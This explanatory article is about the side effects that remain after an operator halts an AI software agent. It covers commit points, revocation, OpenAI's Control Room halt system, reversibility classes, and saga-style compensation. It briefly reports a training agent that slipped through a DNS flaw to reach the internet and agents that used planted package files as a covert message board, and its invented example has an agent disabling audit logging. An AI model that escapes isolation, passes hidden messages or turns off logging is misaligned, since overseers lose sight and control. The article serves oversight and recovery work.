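# Side effects that persist after a software agent is halted

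## What stopping a software agent does and does not stop

A software agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act on code, computers and online services. Programmers use agents to write and deploy code, and system administrators use them to change databases, rent servers and respond to faults. An operator can halt an agent by ending its run, so that the model produces no further output or tool calls. A residual effect is anything the agent caused that is still running, still changed or still to happen after the halt. Examples include a job scheduled to run at night, a rented server, a weakened security setting and an email in a customer's inbox. Halting the agent removes none of these, so somebody has to find and deal with each one.

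### How an agent works and where its actions land

The model in an agent only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for the company's coding agent, divides this cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Anthropic's guide for developers who build their own agents describes the same loop, which repeats until the task is complete. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes much the same loop in Codex, its coding agent.

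One short instruction can lead an agent to take many actions. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives the example of a request to fix a bug in a program's login module. The agent might read several files, run the tests, edit the code, run the tests again, fix a style error and run the tests once more before saving a final version. The model does the reasoning at each step, while the harness executes the commands, collects their output, manages permissions and determines when the loop is done.

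Every effect an agent has happens outside the model, on the machine that carries out the tool call. That may be the computer running the harness, where the agent edits files and starts programs. Often the call goes to a shared system, such as a code repository or production database, or to an account with a cloud provider. Some calls reach machines that belong to strangers, as when an agent publishes a package or sends an email. To act on a remote service, the agent needs a credential, which is a key or token that the service accepts as proof of permission. The service checks the credential but usually cannot distinguish a request sent by a model from one sent by a script or a person.

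An agent can also start sub-agents. Each is another model running in its own loop, with part of the task and often its own credentials. The numbers can be large. OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures.

### The commit point

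A halt can prevent an action only if it comes before the action's commit point, after which the sender can no longer stop the action from taking effect. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, place this point at the receiving service's last decision, after which the effect can proceed without another permission check. They count later delivery or settlement as part of the same act. An email therefore passes its commit point when the recipient's mail server accepts it, even if the recipient opens it the next morning.

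In-flight work is work that started or joined a queue before the halt but has not yet reached its commit point. An operator can still prevent it from committing. Once an action has committed, the operator can only repair the result, and how well the repair works depends on whether the effect can be undone exactly, offset acceptably, or neither.

A single tool call can have both a committed effect and a pending one. When an agent schedules a job for 02:00, it changes the scheduler immediately, but the job remains pending until then. Deleting the entry at midnight prevents the job from running, while deleting it at 02:05 does not undo what the job did in the previous five minutes.

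### Output, process, authority and effects

"The agent has stopped" can mean that the model produces no more output, that the local process has exited, that services no longer accept the agent's authority, or that the effects it started have ended. Each can be true while the next is false.

A halt system at OpenAI shows how quickly a model's output alone can be stopped. The company built it for the research infrastructure where it trains and tests models. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system "halts model output within 35 seconds" of a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the system as part of the company's wider safety measures.

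OpenAI stops a job by refusing its requests for model output, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the research models. When they find a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time that job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software caches permission results for a short time, so a stopped job may keep receiving output until the software checks again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

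This is a strong design for silencing a model. The refusal happens where the model runs, so it works even if the researcher wrote the job without a stop function, as 日本時事新聞 points out. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses requests by default. That default already applies to all research jobs on OpenAI's frontier models.

The 35 seconds start only once a person or a monitor has decided to stop the job. An incident on 20 September 2026 illustrates the delay that can come first. An agent in training used a faulty setting in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job stopped only 2.5 hours after that. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that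 a model has reached the internet.

The figure also applies only to the model's output. 凤凰网 paraphrases it as the time until a job can no longer run at all, which is fair for a job that needs the model at every step, but not for a command that the job launched a minute earlier. Refusing the next request for output prevents the next tool call, but the previous one has already been sent. A developer might use this mechanism to satisfy a stop requirement, a rule that it must be able to halt an AI system, and still leave every residual effect in place.

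OpenAI's training runs have no live internet access, which limits what a research agent can leave behind but does not eliminate it. In July 2026, during an internal security test, one of the company's models wrote files into an internal service for software packages, and separate agents that should have had no contact used those files as a message board. Such files remain after the agent that wrote them is halted, and later agents can read them. A model can leave more behind once OpenAI's staff use it for ordinary work because, 日本時事新聞 reports, it can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Customers' use runs on a different architecture with its own arrangements for taking a model offline, so customers can infer little about their own agents from the 35-second figure.

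The programs around a model can keep running after the model stops producing output. Suppose the agent's last tool call started a script that rewrites two million database rows. The script doesn't need the model, so it runs to the end unless somebody kills it, and a harness waiting for its result may stay alive too. The harness may also remain usable if one model provider refuses its requests. Codex's command-line version can work with any model that supports the right interface, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), so the same process could in principle continue with another provider's model.

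Killing an agent's process ends what runs on that machine, but a cloud provider will still accept the agent's key because the provider has no record of the process. In Zhu and Wang's analysis, process exit proves only that one observed process terminated. They list objects that can hold or use an agent's authority after the agent is gone, including child processes, delegated credentials, login sessions, queue records, timers, reservations, retry records and webhooks (automatic calls from one service to another when an event occurs).

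Revocation means withdrawing a credential or permission so that services no longer accept it. It stops more than halting the agent does, but many services check permission only once, at the start. Before the revocation, an agent may have used a token to create a second token, set up a lasting job, or approve the preparation of a transaction whose final step needs no token. A server that the agent rented with a valid key keeps running after the key is revoked.

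Zhu and Wang construct a case in which an agent's action can still take effect after the operator has stopped the agent. A remote worker program serves two independent authorities, A and B. Under A, an agent puts a message on a durable queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The operator then receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees the local process exit. All three observations are correct, but the queue had already accepted the message, so the worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a real effect. Deleting the worker would prevent that but would also break legitimate work under B.

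An effect scheduled before a software agent is stopped can still happen if the stop only cancels the task or only withdraws authority where it was issued. In tests, the effect went through in both executions that only cancelled the task and in the one that only retired the authority at its source. A fence, which is a check at the place where the effect happens that refuses work authorised before a given cut-off, blocked it. The fence also held after a restart and against a leftover process. Because the test suite is small and involves no real cloud provider, it cannot show how often late effects occur in practice.

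### An invented example: the web shop

In this invented example, the operator of a web shop tells an agent at 13:10 to make the shop faster and gives it access to the code, the database, the cloud account and the mailing system. The operator halts the agent at 14:00. Its model produces no more output and its local process exits, but eleven residual effects remain.

| No. | Residual effect | Position at 14:00 | If nobody acts |
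|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A code change, merged and deployed at 13:20 | Live for 40 minutes | It serves every visitor, and other programmers build on top of it |
| 2 | A dropped database column | Missing, with its data | Programs that need the column fail; backups that still contain it expire on their usual schedule |
| 3 | A job set for 02:00 | Waiting | It runs 12 hours after the halt, probably with nobody watching |
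| 4 | 40 queued messages | Waiting | The shop's worker programs take them from the queue and act on them |
| 5 | A sub-agent | Still running | It goes on making tool calls and adds new effects to this list |
| 6 | 12 servers at $3 an hour each | Running | They cost $36 an hour, or $864 a day, until someone shuts them down |
| 7 | An access key valid for 90 days | Working | Anyone with a copy can use its permissions until it expires |
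| 8 | A firewall rule open to every address | In force | Anyone on the internet can try to connect, with no end date |
| 9 | Audit logging, off since 13:35 | Off | The log has no record of the agent's last 25 minutes or of anything since |
| 10 | A library version on a public registry | Available to all | Other people's software downloads it and includes it |
| 11 | 300 emails to customers | In the customers' inboxes | Customers read them, reply to them and act on them |

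The scheduled job and the queued messages are in-flight work with very different deadlines. The operator has until 02:00 to remove the job, but the queue may be empty before the operator finishes reading the list. The sub-agent may have in-flight work of its own, and the table is out of date as long as the sub-agent runs. If the sub-agent runs as a separate job, any halt that works by job identifier will stop it only when someone includes that job too.

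The servers are the most visible effect because they appear on a bill, but at $864 a day they are probably among the least serious. The open firewall rule costs nothing, but it could let in an intruder that same afternoon. The logging gap is also worse than it looks, because it covers half of the run. Only the deployment at 13:20 and the change to the logging setting at 13:35 have known times. Any of the other nine effects may have happened during the unlogged half, as may a twelfth that nobody has noticed.

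### The order of the work

Before the run, the operator can save copies of what the agent may change, limit its credentials and keep the logs out of its reach. After a halt, the operator first stops what is pending, which in the shop means the queue, the sub-agent and the 02:00 job. The next step is to revoke credentials, because someone with a working key could create new effects while the operator is still counting the old ones. Then the operator lists everything the agent created, changed, sent or scheduled. Because the shop's log was switched off at 13:35, that list has to draw on other records, such as the cloud provider's bill and the mail server's history.

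Restoration follows the list and covers what the operator controls, here the code, the data, the servers and the settings. The operator should close the firewall rule and switch logging back on straight away, without waiting for the list, because each takes only a minute. Before doing so, the operator should record the settings as the agent left them. Correction deals with what the operator no longer controls, here the library in other people's software and the emails in 300 inboxes. Verification comes last and has to establish that each known effect has been dealt with and that nothing the agent authorised can still cause a new one.

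## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

After a halt, an operator has to decide whether to undo, compensate for, or accept each remaining effect. An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if exact restoration is impossible but a further action can offset the change and leave an acceptable difference, as a refund does for a payment. It is irreversible if no one can restore the earlier state or acceptably compensate for the change.

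Operators need to sort an agent's actions twice. Before the run, they sort them to help decide what the agent may do without asking. They sort them again after the halt to decide how to repair the effects. An action may then belong in a different class, because the operator now knows what the agent sent, who has seen it and what other people have done since.

### Formal definitions and the reversibility ratio

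Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, define the classes by what an action does to the world outside the agent. They set aside the agent's own context, since a harness can always cut that back to an earlier point. If exec(a) is the effect of carrying out action a, the four classes are:

- **Idempotent:** the action leaves the world unchanged, like reading a file or querying a database.
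- **Reversible:** an inverse action a⁻¹ exists, and carrying out a and then a⁻¹ amounts to no change at all. Creating a file and deleting it is an example.
- **Compensable:** no exact inverse exists, but a compensating action comp(a) leaves the world in a state that the task's requirements allow. Zhai and colleagues give the example of an email followed by a correction.
- **Irreversible:** no compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive. Their examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

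"Idempotent" is a confusing name for the harmless class, and "read-only" would be clearer. An action is normally called idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once, which is true of deleting a file.

The definitions imply a minimum amount of work to correct a mistake. A read-only action takes no work to correct, and a reversible one takes as much work as performing its inverse. Compensation always takes some work, and if an irreversible action conflicts with the new requirements, no repair can fully meet them. A more capable model doesn't lower these minimums once the agent has acted.

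The reversibility ratio of a task is the share of available tools that are read-only or reversible. If an agent has 20 tools and 16 are read-only or reversible, the ratio is 0.8. The operator can calculate the ratio before the run, but it ignores how often the agent calls each tool. The agent in this example could send 300 emails with one of its other four tools. Zhai and colleagues also use the ratio to derive a minimum for the expected number of costly actions, but this minimum would hold only if the agent called its tools about equally often.

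Their experiment only partly supports the ratio. They used simulated tools for planning events, arranging travel and publishing reports, and changed the agent's instructions partway through. One agent rolled back to its first conflicting action, while another had known the new instructions from the start. A judge model scored the results from 1 to 5. At a ratio of 1.0, the agent that rolled back scored 0.19 points lower. The gap was 0.77 points at a ratio of 0.75, 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.25. Including some compensable or irreversible tools clearly widened the gap, but including more of them did not reliably widen it further.

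### Five classes and three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes, called Reversibility Classes, and attach a suggested rule to each.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because no outside state changed | Act alone |
| R1 | Restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
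| R2 | Compensable | A known further action with a bounded cost and an accepted result | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing can recall it or compensate for it | Never act alone |

R1 corresponds to reversible actions, R2 to compensable ones and R4 to irreversible ones. R3 is a more practical category that includes changes to access, credentials and availability. An operator cleaning up after a halt still has to work out whether each R3 effect is compensable.

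An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. A record that the actor can reach must contain the full earlier state. The same actor must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. For instance, an audit log might contain the old value of a setting, but the agent may not have permission to restore it, and an outsider may already have relied on the new value.

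When one call has several effects, the effect that is hardest to undo determines the class. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent runtime that applies the same principle, computing a tool's tier from its least recoverable effect and not letting the tool declare its own. Waghmare and Sufi put any call they cannot recognise in R4.

### What 536 draft labels can and cannot show

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels, with AI help, for 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a common standard through which programs called servers offer tools to agents. In this draft, 333 tools are labelled R0. The other 203 can change something, and of these, 115 (57%) are labelled R4, 39 R3, 18 R2 and 31 R1.

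MCP tools can also carry their own annotations, four optional hints that indicate whether a tool changes anything, whether the change is destructive, whether repeating the call is safe and whether the tool deals with outside entities (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and 118 of these classes differed from the draft labels. The class based on the hints was more severe for 85 tools and milder for 33. Ten tools with a draft label of R4 had a hint marking them as read-only.

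Part of the mismatch arises because the hints cannot express compensation, so they differed from the draft labels on all 13 comparable R2 tools. If the operator required approval from R2 upwards, using the hints instead of the labels would exempt 20 tools that need approval under the labels and require approval for 41 that don't.

Many tools have no hints. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, found no hints on 26.0% of 98,291 tools. One publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and filled in every hint. Excluding that publisher, the share without hints rises to 47.2%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no hints. Under the Model Context Protocol, developers should assume that a tool is destructive if its destructive hint is blank, and should never base decisions on hints from a server they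 do not trust.

The draft labels are not a reliable standard either. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, but only 75 ratings matched the draft. Another 67 were more severe and six were milder. The sample included all 31 tools with a draft label of R1. Sufi kept one at R1 and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The two sets of labels rested on different assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it. This wasn't an independent check, because Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches from an AI's proposals. Even so, the claim that the original state can be restored exactly evidently needs the most testing.

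The registry also cannot show how often agents do irreversible things. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. That doesn't contradict the registry's 21.5% of tools in R4, because agents use most of their calls to read and edit. At Anthropic's average rate, an agent that makes 500 calls would make four irreversible ones. Anthropic's model Claude labeled each call in isolation, so the figure could miss harm that builds up over several calls.

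### The later-writer problem

Restoring the state from before an agent's action can erase changes that a person or another program made later to the same file, table or setting. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files with three recovery methods, using four versions of each file. The outcome was the same for all four versions.

| Since the agent's edit | Restore the whole old copy | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Merge |
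|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has edited the file | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
| A colleague has edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to decide | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's work |
| A colleague has edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to decide | Leaves the file for a person to decide |

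The merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and undoes only the agent's changes. Where the agent's edits overlap with the colleague's, the merge cannot determine what the colleague would want. The test system blocked the agent from editing a file that had no saved copy.

Even with version control, an attempt to undo an agent's action can fail or be incomplete. In Git, a tool for recording versions of code, the usual way to undo a commit is to move the branch back by one commit. In one test, a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, so this command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file remained on disk. In another test, the agent had committed during an unfinished merge, and the same command restored the files but lost Git's record of the merge.

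The tests with SQLite, a small database system, produced a failure that would be easier to miss. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and dropping the table to undo the agent's change also erased the row. The database then looked the same as before the agent acted, so a check against the starting state would have passed. An operator needs to check both that the agent's change is gone and that later legitimate work is still there.

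In SQLite, dropping a table doesn't always exactly undo its creation. Dropping a table with automatic numbering left an empty internal table behind, so under a strict definition, creating such a table is compensable. A changed row was easier to handle if the test system had saved the old value, because a conditional update could restore it unless somebody had changed the row again. The database's own rollback command could not reverse the agent's change by then because it had already committed.

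Waghmare and Sufi tested 16 Git and SQLite scenarios on artificial local data, making changes one after another. The results show that the failures can happen, but not how often. They did not test what happens when somebody writes to a file during recovery.

### Arguments, timing and audience

A tool's name does not reliably indicate the class of a particular call. A database query that begins with SELECT, which normally reads data, can call a function that changes it. During Sufi's review, the AI recommended R0 for a browser tool that searches a page, overlooking an option that writes the result to a file. Waghmare and Sufi therefore start from the tool's worst effect and lower the class only for specific arguments they can recognise as safer. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that every operation should declare whether it is reversible and supply its inverse, but the declaration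 would also have to account for arguments.

Whether an action can be undone can depend as much on the surrounding software as on the action's arguments. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich text editor.

An operator can still cancel an action before its commit point. *Atomix* (2026) classifies effects by whether they can be reversed and whether the system can delay them. It holds emails and transfers until the whole task commits, so an operator can cancel one before then by deleting the waiting request. Recovery can also become harder over time, since a deleted record can't be recovered after its last backup expires.

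An operator can also compensate too early. Trofimov and Novikov describe a payment for which no confirmation arrives. If the payment never went through, an immediate refund gives away money. The operator has to find out first whether it went through, or use a refund tool that checks automatically.

Whether deleting something really withdraws it depends on its audience. *Cordon* (2026) distinguishes local changes, which a system can roll back, from visible effects, which it can only delay, audit or compensate for. Trofimov and Novikov describe one resulting failure, "phantom compensation", in which an agent withdraws an offer that a supplier has already acted on. *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that payments and messages often cannot literally be undone because the agent does not own the place where they end up.

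Even a read-only call can leak data. Fetching a web page sends a request to an outside server, and the address can carry private data. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs through a guard that asks for approval when an agent that has already read data makes such a request. The guard stopped all 29 attack actions that they could identify, while a rule that stopped only writes caught 18. It caught the other 11 because it treats web requests as possible leaks. In ordinary runs, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule.

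### Looking for an undo path before a call

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that searches for a way back before it allows an agent to act. A person first lists, for each tool that changes something, what could undo or compensate for it. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR checks the list against the current records and works backwards to a sequence of undo steps. It gives each step a score from 0 to 1:

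- An exact inverse scores w, the author's confidence in that entry.
- An action that can undo itself under some condition scores w if the condition holds, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating step scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss represents a fee or other lasting difference.
- An action that uses up something irreplaceable or sends something outside the system scores 0.

The sequence receives the score of its weakest step, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, a compensating step with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2 scores 0.72, so POLAR would refuse the call even if every other step scored 1. Because the rule takes the minimum, a long series of easy steps can't offset one that nobody can undo.

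Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, while the two strongest scored lower. Five of the six did worse in retail, where POLAR often refused returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted, because it counted them as external effects.

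It is unclear how much the search contributed. In one airline test, Kang and colleagues limited POLAR to exact inverses. The airline tools had none, so POLAR refused almost every change. That version gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The benefit may have come simply from stopping weaker models from acting. Task scores do not measure prevented harm, and POLAR never runs the undo path to see if it works. It also checks the records at the time of the call, before any later writer can change them.

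The list of undo steps is probably more useful to an operator than the score. After a halt, the operator can start repairs from the list, as long as somebody checks each step against the current state.

### The web shop's eleven effects

The classes below apply at 14:00, when the operator halts the shop's agent.

| No. | Residual effect | Class at 14:00 | What the class depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
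| 1 | Deployed code change | Compensable | The old version can return, but visitors have used the new one for 40 minutes |
| 2 | Dropped database column | Compensable | A backup must still contain the column; without one, the loss is irreversible |
| 3 | Job set for 02:00 | Reversible | The operator must delete it before it runs |
| 4 | 40 queued messages | Reversible | The operator must remove them before a worker program takes them |
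| 5 | Running sub-agent | No single class | Each of its actions needs its own class |
| 6 | 12 rented servers | Compensable | Shutting them down leaves a bill |
| 7 | Access key | Compensable | Nobody must have used it to copy private data |
| 8 | Open firewall rule | Compensable | No intruder must have used it to copy private data |
| 9 | Audit logging switched off | Irreversible | Nobody can record the missing events afterwards |
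| 10 | Published library version | Irreversible | Other people already have copies |
| 11 | 300 emails | Compensable or irreversible | The contents decide |

An operator who looked only at the list of machines would count creating the servers as reversible, because deleting them restores the list, but deleting them doesn't recover the money spent on them. The agent had been running for only 50 minutes, so if the provider charges by the minute, the bill at 14:00 is at most $30, which most shops would accept.

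The dropped column is harder to classify. If the last backup ran at 03:00 and the agent dropped the column at 13:30, the backup lacks ten and a half hours of new values, so the column cannot be restored exactly. Restoring the whole database would be worse, because it would also erase every order since 03:00. Compensation means recovering only the column and either accepting the missing values or reconstructing them.

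Waghmare and Sufi would put the access key and the firewall rule in R3. The operator can quickly revoke the key and close the rule, but neither step shows what happened in the meantime. The audit log cannot show what happened after 13:35, so the operator should treat both classifications as provisional until other records do.

Switching the audit log back on is equally quick, but this reverses only the setting. The record of what happened while the log was off can't be fully reconstructed, because the shop's other records won't show every command.

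Publishing the library is irreversible even if the registry agrees to withdraw it, because copies remain in other people's software. Releasing a corrected version may adequately compensate for an ordinary bug, but not for a password that the agent accidentally included.

The sources classify sent emails differently. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, while Waghmare and Sufi place content sent to outsiders in R4 and Anthropic uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Before a run, the stricter label makes sense because the operator does not know what the agent will write. After the halt, the operator can read the 300 emails. A prompt correction may be enough if they gave the wrong delivery date and the customers have not yet acted on it, but a second email cannot undo the disclosure of other customers' addresses.

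## Preparing undo steps before the agent runs

Many undo steps need information that is easy to save while the agent is acting and hard to find afterwards. Cancelling a booking requires the booking reference, and restoring a setting requires its old value. The operator also has to know which undo step offsets each action and in what order to run the steps. All of this is easier to work out before the run than in the first hour after a halt.

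### How a saga works

Database designers faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. A database usually runs a task as a transaction, so that either all of the task's changes take effect or none do. To do this, it typically locks the data until the task finishes, so a task that runs for hours makes other tasks that need the same data wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in *SAGAS* (1987) that such a task be split into short transactions, each of which commits as soon as it finishes.

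They called the result a saga. Its steps are T1, T2, …, Tn, and each step Ti has a compensating action Ci that offsets what Ti did. The last step needs no compensating action if completing it also ends the saga. The system guarantees one of two sequences:

- T1, T2, …, Tn, if the task finishes
- T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1, if the task fails or someone abandons it after step j

Suppose a travel program has to reserve five seats and stops after three. The system cancels the third reservation, then the second, then the first. It works backwards because a later step may depend on an earlier one. If an agent rents a server and then points a web address at it, the operator should change the address back before deleting the server, or the address will send visitors to a machine that no longer exists.

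A compensating action reverses the saga's own change rather than restoring the old data. Suppose a flight had 40 reservations, the saga added one, and another customer then booked, bringing the total to 42. The cancellation has to subtract one, because writing back 40 would also erase the other customer's booking, which is the later-writer problem.

Because each step of a saga commits immediately, other people can see and use its results before the system undoes them. A customer may find a flight full and book elsewhere an hour before a cancellation frees a seat. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, the system does not notify anyone who saw the earlier state when a compensating action runs. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, describe the purpose of compensation as undoing one piece of work without undoing everything that others built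 on it. A rollback can therefore succeed at every step and still leave people acting on information that is no longer true.

Some sagas contain a step, which Microsoft calls the pivot transaction, after which the system must finish the task rather than undo it. Once this step succeeds, the earlier compensating actions no longer apply, and the remaining steps must be ones the system can safely repeat until they succeed. An agent that will cut prices and announce the cut by email should therefore change the prices first, since the shop can easily change them back but can't take back the emails.

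Halting an agent just after the pivot leaves some work to finish as well as some to undo. If the agent has emailed half of the customers about new prices, restoring the old prices would make those emails false. Someone other than the agent may have to complete the task.

### The log, repeated requests and restored checkpoints

A saga system can only undo what it has a record of. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, the system logs each saga command before acting on it, together with the compensating action and the inputs that action will need. After a crash, the system looks for sagas that have a start record but no end record. It starts from the last successful step that still needs compensation and works backwards. The system also logs the order to abandon a saga before starting the rollback, in case it crashes partway through.

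The same method suits an agent. Before each call, the harness should record the intended action and its arguments. After the call, it should record the result, including any reference number the service returned. An entry with no result marks a call whose outcome is unknown. The log has to be kept where the agent cannot reach it, unlike the web shop's audit log.

The code for the compensating actions needs the same protection. Garcia-Molina and Salem point out that an ordinary database can recover from its log alone, whereas a saga system also needs the compensating programs. An undo script offers little protection if it is stored on a server that the agent can delete.

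Recovery often means sending a request again, which is safe only if the request is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Setting the number of servers to 12 is idempotent, but adding 12 servers is not. For requests that aren't idempotent, many services accept an idempotency key, a unique label attached to the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service doesn't repeat the action. Compensating actions need keys too, because a refund sent twice pays the customer twice. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes building keys, advance logging and automatic compensation into the ready-made skills that agents use, so that the agent doesn't have to manage them.

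Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can defeat this protection. Suppose the harness saves the agent's state at 10:00, the agent pays an invoice at 10:05, and the harness then crashes and restores the 10:00 state. The agent has no record of the payment, so it pays again. An ordinary program would probably send an identical request, which the service could recognise as a repeat. A model may word the request slightly differently or generate a new key, and the service will then treat it as a new payment. ACRFence is meant to prevent this.

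The original saga design avoids duplicating a step's effects by combining backward and forward recovery. If the system saved its state after T1 and crashed after T2, it runs C2 to undo T2 before it restarts, so the full history is T1, T2, C2, T2. Restoring only the agent's memory leaves the effects of the first T2 in place. Where T2 has no compensating action, as with many payments, the harness has to check the log before it lets the agent act again. The harness should also generate the idempotency key from the task and the step, rather than leave that to the model.

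### Undo systems built for agents

*Always-On Agents*, a survey of work on agents that keep information between sessions, found that only 27 of 435 works expose any rollback mechanism, compared with 269 that deal with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that only revert the agent's own memory, as well as systems that compensate for a half-finished workflow or undo an effect in the outside world. According to the survey, the figure almost certainly overstates how many can undo outside effects.

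Undo steps are harder to prepare for agents than for the programs of 1987, because a programmer who writes a saga knows its steps in advance, while an agent chooses them as it goes. SagaLLM, by Edward Chang and Longling Geng, addresses this by having a language model draw up a plan first, which a person then validates. The model turns the plan into a program with a compensating action for each operation, and if a step fails, the program runs these actions in reverse order. This account comes from *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), who built a rival system. They object that SagaLLM relies on the model to choose the compensating actions and find their inputs, and that it must plan again whenever something unexpected happens.

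The RAC system lets the agent improvise while software between the agent and its tools logs every call. When a call fails, a separate manager program retries it if the fault looks temporary, and otherwise has a model suggest an alternative tool. If neither works, the manager compensates for every completed call in reverse order and reports what happened to the agent. To undo "book flight", for example, it calls "cancel flight" with the confirmation number from the original booking. A developer can specify such pairs in the agent's settings or in the tool's description; otherwise, a model guesses them.

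Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, a plain agent, and an agent whose instructions explained how to recover. The hardest tests were three problems with failures that the task description did not mention. Each system attempted each problem three times, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Problem | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily, so retrying works | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
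| Machines fail permanently, so the agent has to give up cleanly | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails, so the agent has to cancel the other two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight problem is the closest to a cleanup after a halt, and the result there is weak. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four systems failed it in all three runs, though three runs are very few. On one of the easier planning problems, the paper reports RAC's result with GPT-5.4 as three out of three in one place and one out of three in another. SagaLLM may have been at a disadvantage because Perera and colleagues had to modify its published code to get it to run.

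Replanning does look dangerous, though. When Perera and colleagues ran SagaLLM without its limits on the permanent-failure problem, it went through ten rounds of planning, used five million tokens and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. Outside a test, each compensation would be a request to a real service.

On customer service tasks with predictable failures, RAC and SagaLLM both scored between 97% and 100%, within two percentage points of each other. The plain agent scored 82% on airline tasks, 90% on retail tasks and 45% on telecoms tasks. An agent could also succeed by declining to act, which leaves no side effects, so the scores are weak evidence of how well an agent undoes actions it has already taken.

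If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, a gap that matters more to an operator than any of these scores. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because raising an error for every harmless tool would interrupt ordinary work, and they leave a better one to future research. RAC would therefore treat sending an email that nobody can recall like printing text on a screen, and its rollback could finish without an error while 300 emails remain in customers' inboxes. An operator of such a system should label every tool before the run as read-only, as having a named compensating action, or as having side effects but no compensating action.

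### When a compensating action fails

Compensating actions can fail like any other action. If a halted agent has left eight effects, and each compensating action independently succeeds 97% of the time, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.97⁸, or about 78%. More than one cleanup in five would leave at least one effect in place. For all eight to succeed 95% of the time, each would need a success rate of about 99.4%.

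In RAC's published pseudocode, a failed compensation ends the rollback and returns an error, so the remaining steps don't run. With the figures above, stopping at the first failure leaves an average of 1.0 effects in place, while continuing leaves 0.24. Continuing is right when the effects are independent, but it can do damage when one depends on another, as with the server and the web address. The log should therefore record which steps depend on each other.

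If each failed action got one more attempt, and that attempt were independent of the first, all eight would succeed about 99.3% of the time. But Garcia-Molina and Salem observe that a compensating action that fails because of a bug will probably fail the same way again, so a retry would not be independent in that case. They suggest writing a second version that reaches the same result by a different method, or having a programmer repair the action and run it again. They call human repair inelegant but practical, and note that a saga can wait for it without locking anyone else's data.

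Failures may also share a cause. If all eight actions use one credential that somebody has already revoked, all eight fail. The operator can find most such problems before the run by rehearsing the undo steps in a test account with the credentials that the cleanup will use.

### Holding effects back until the task is complete

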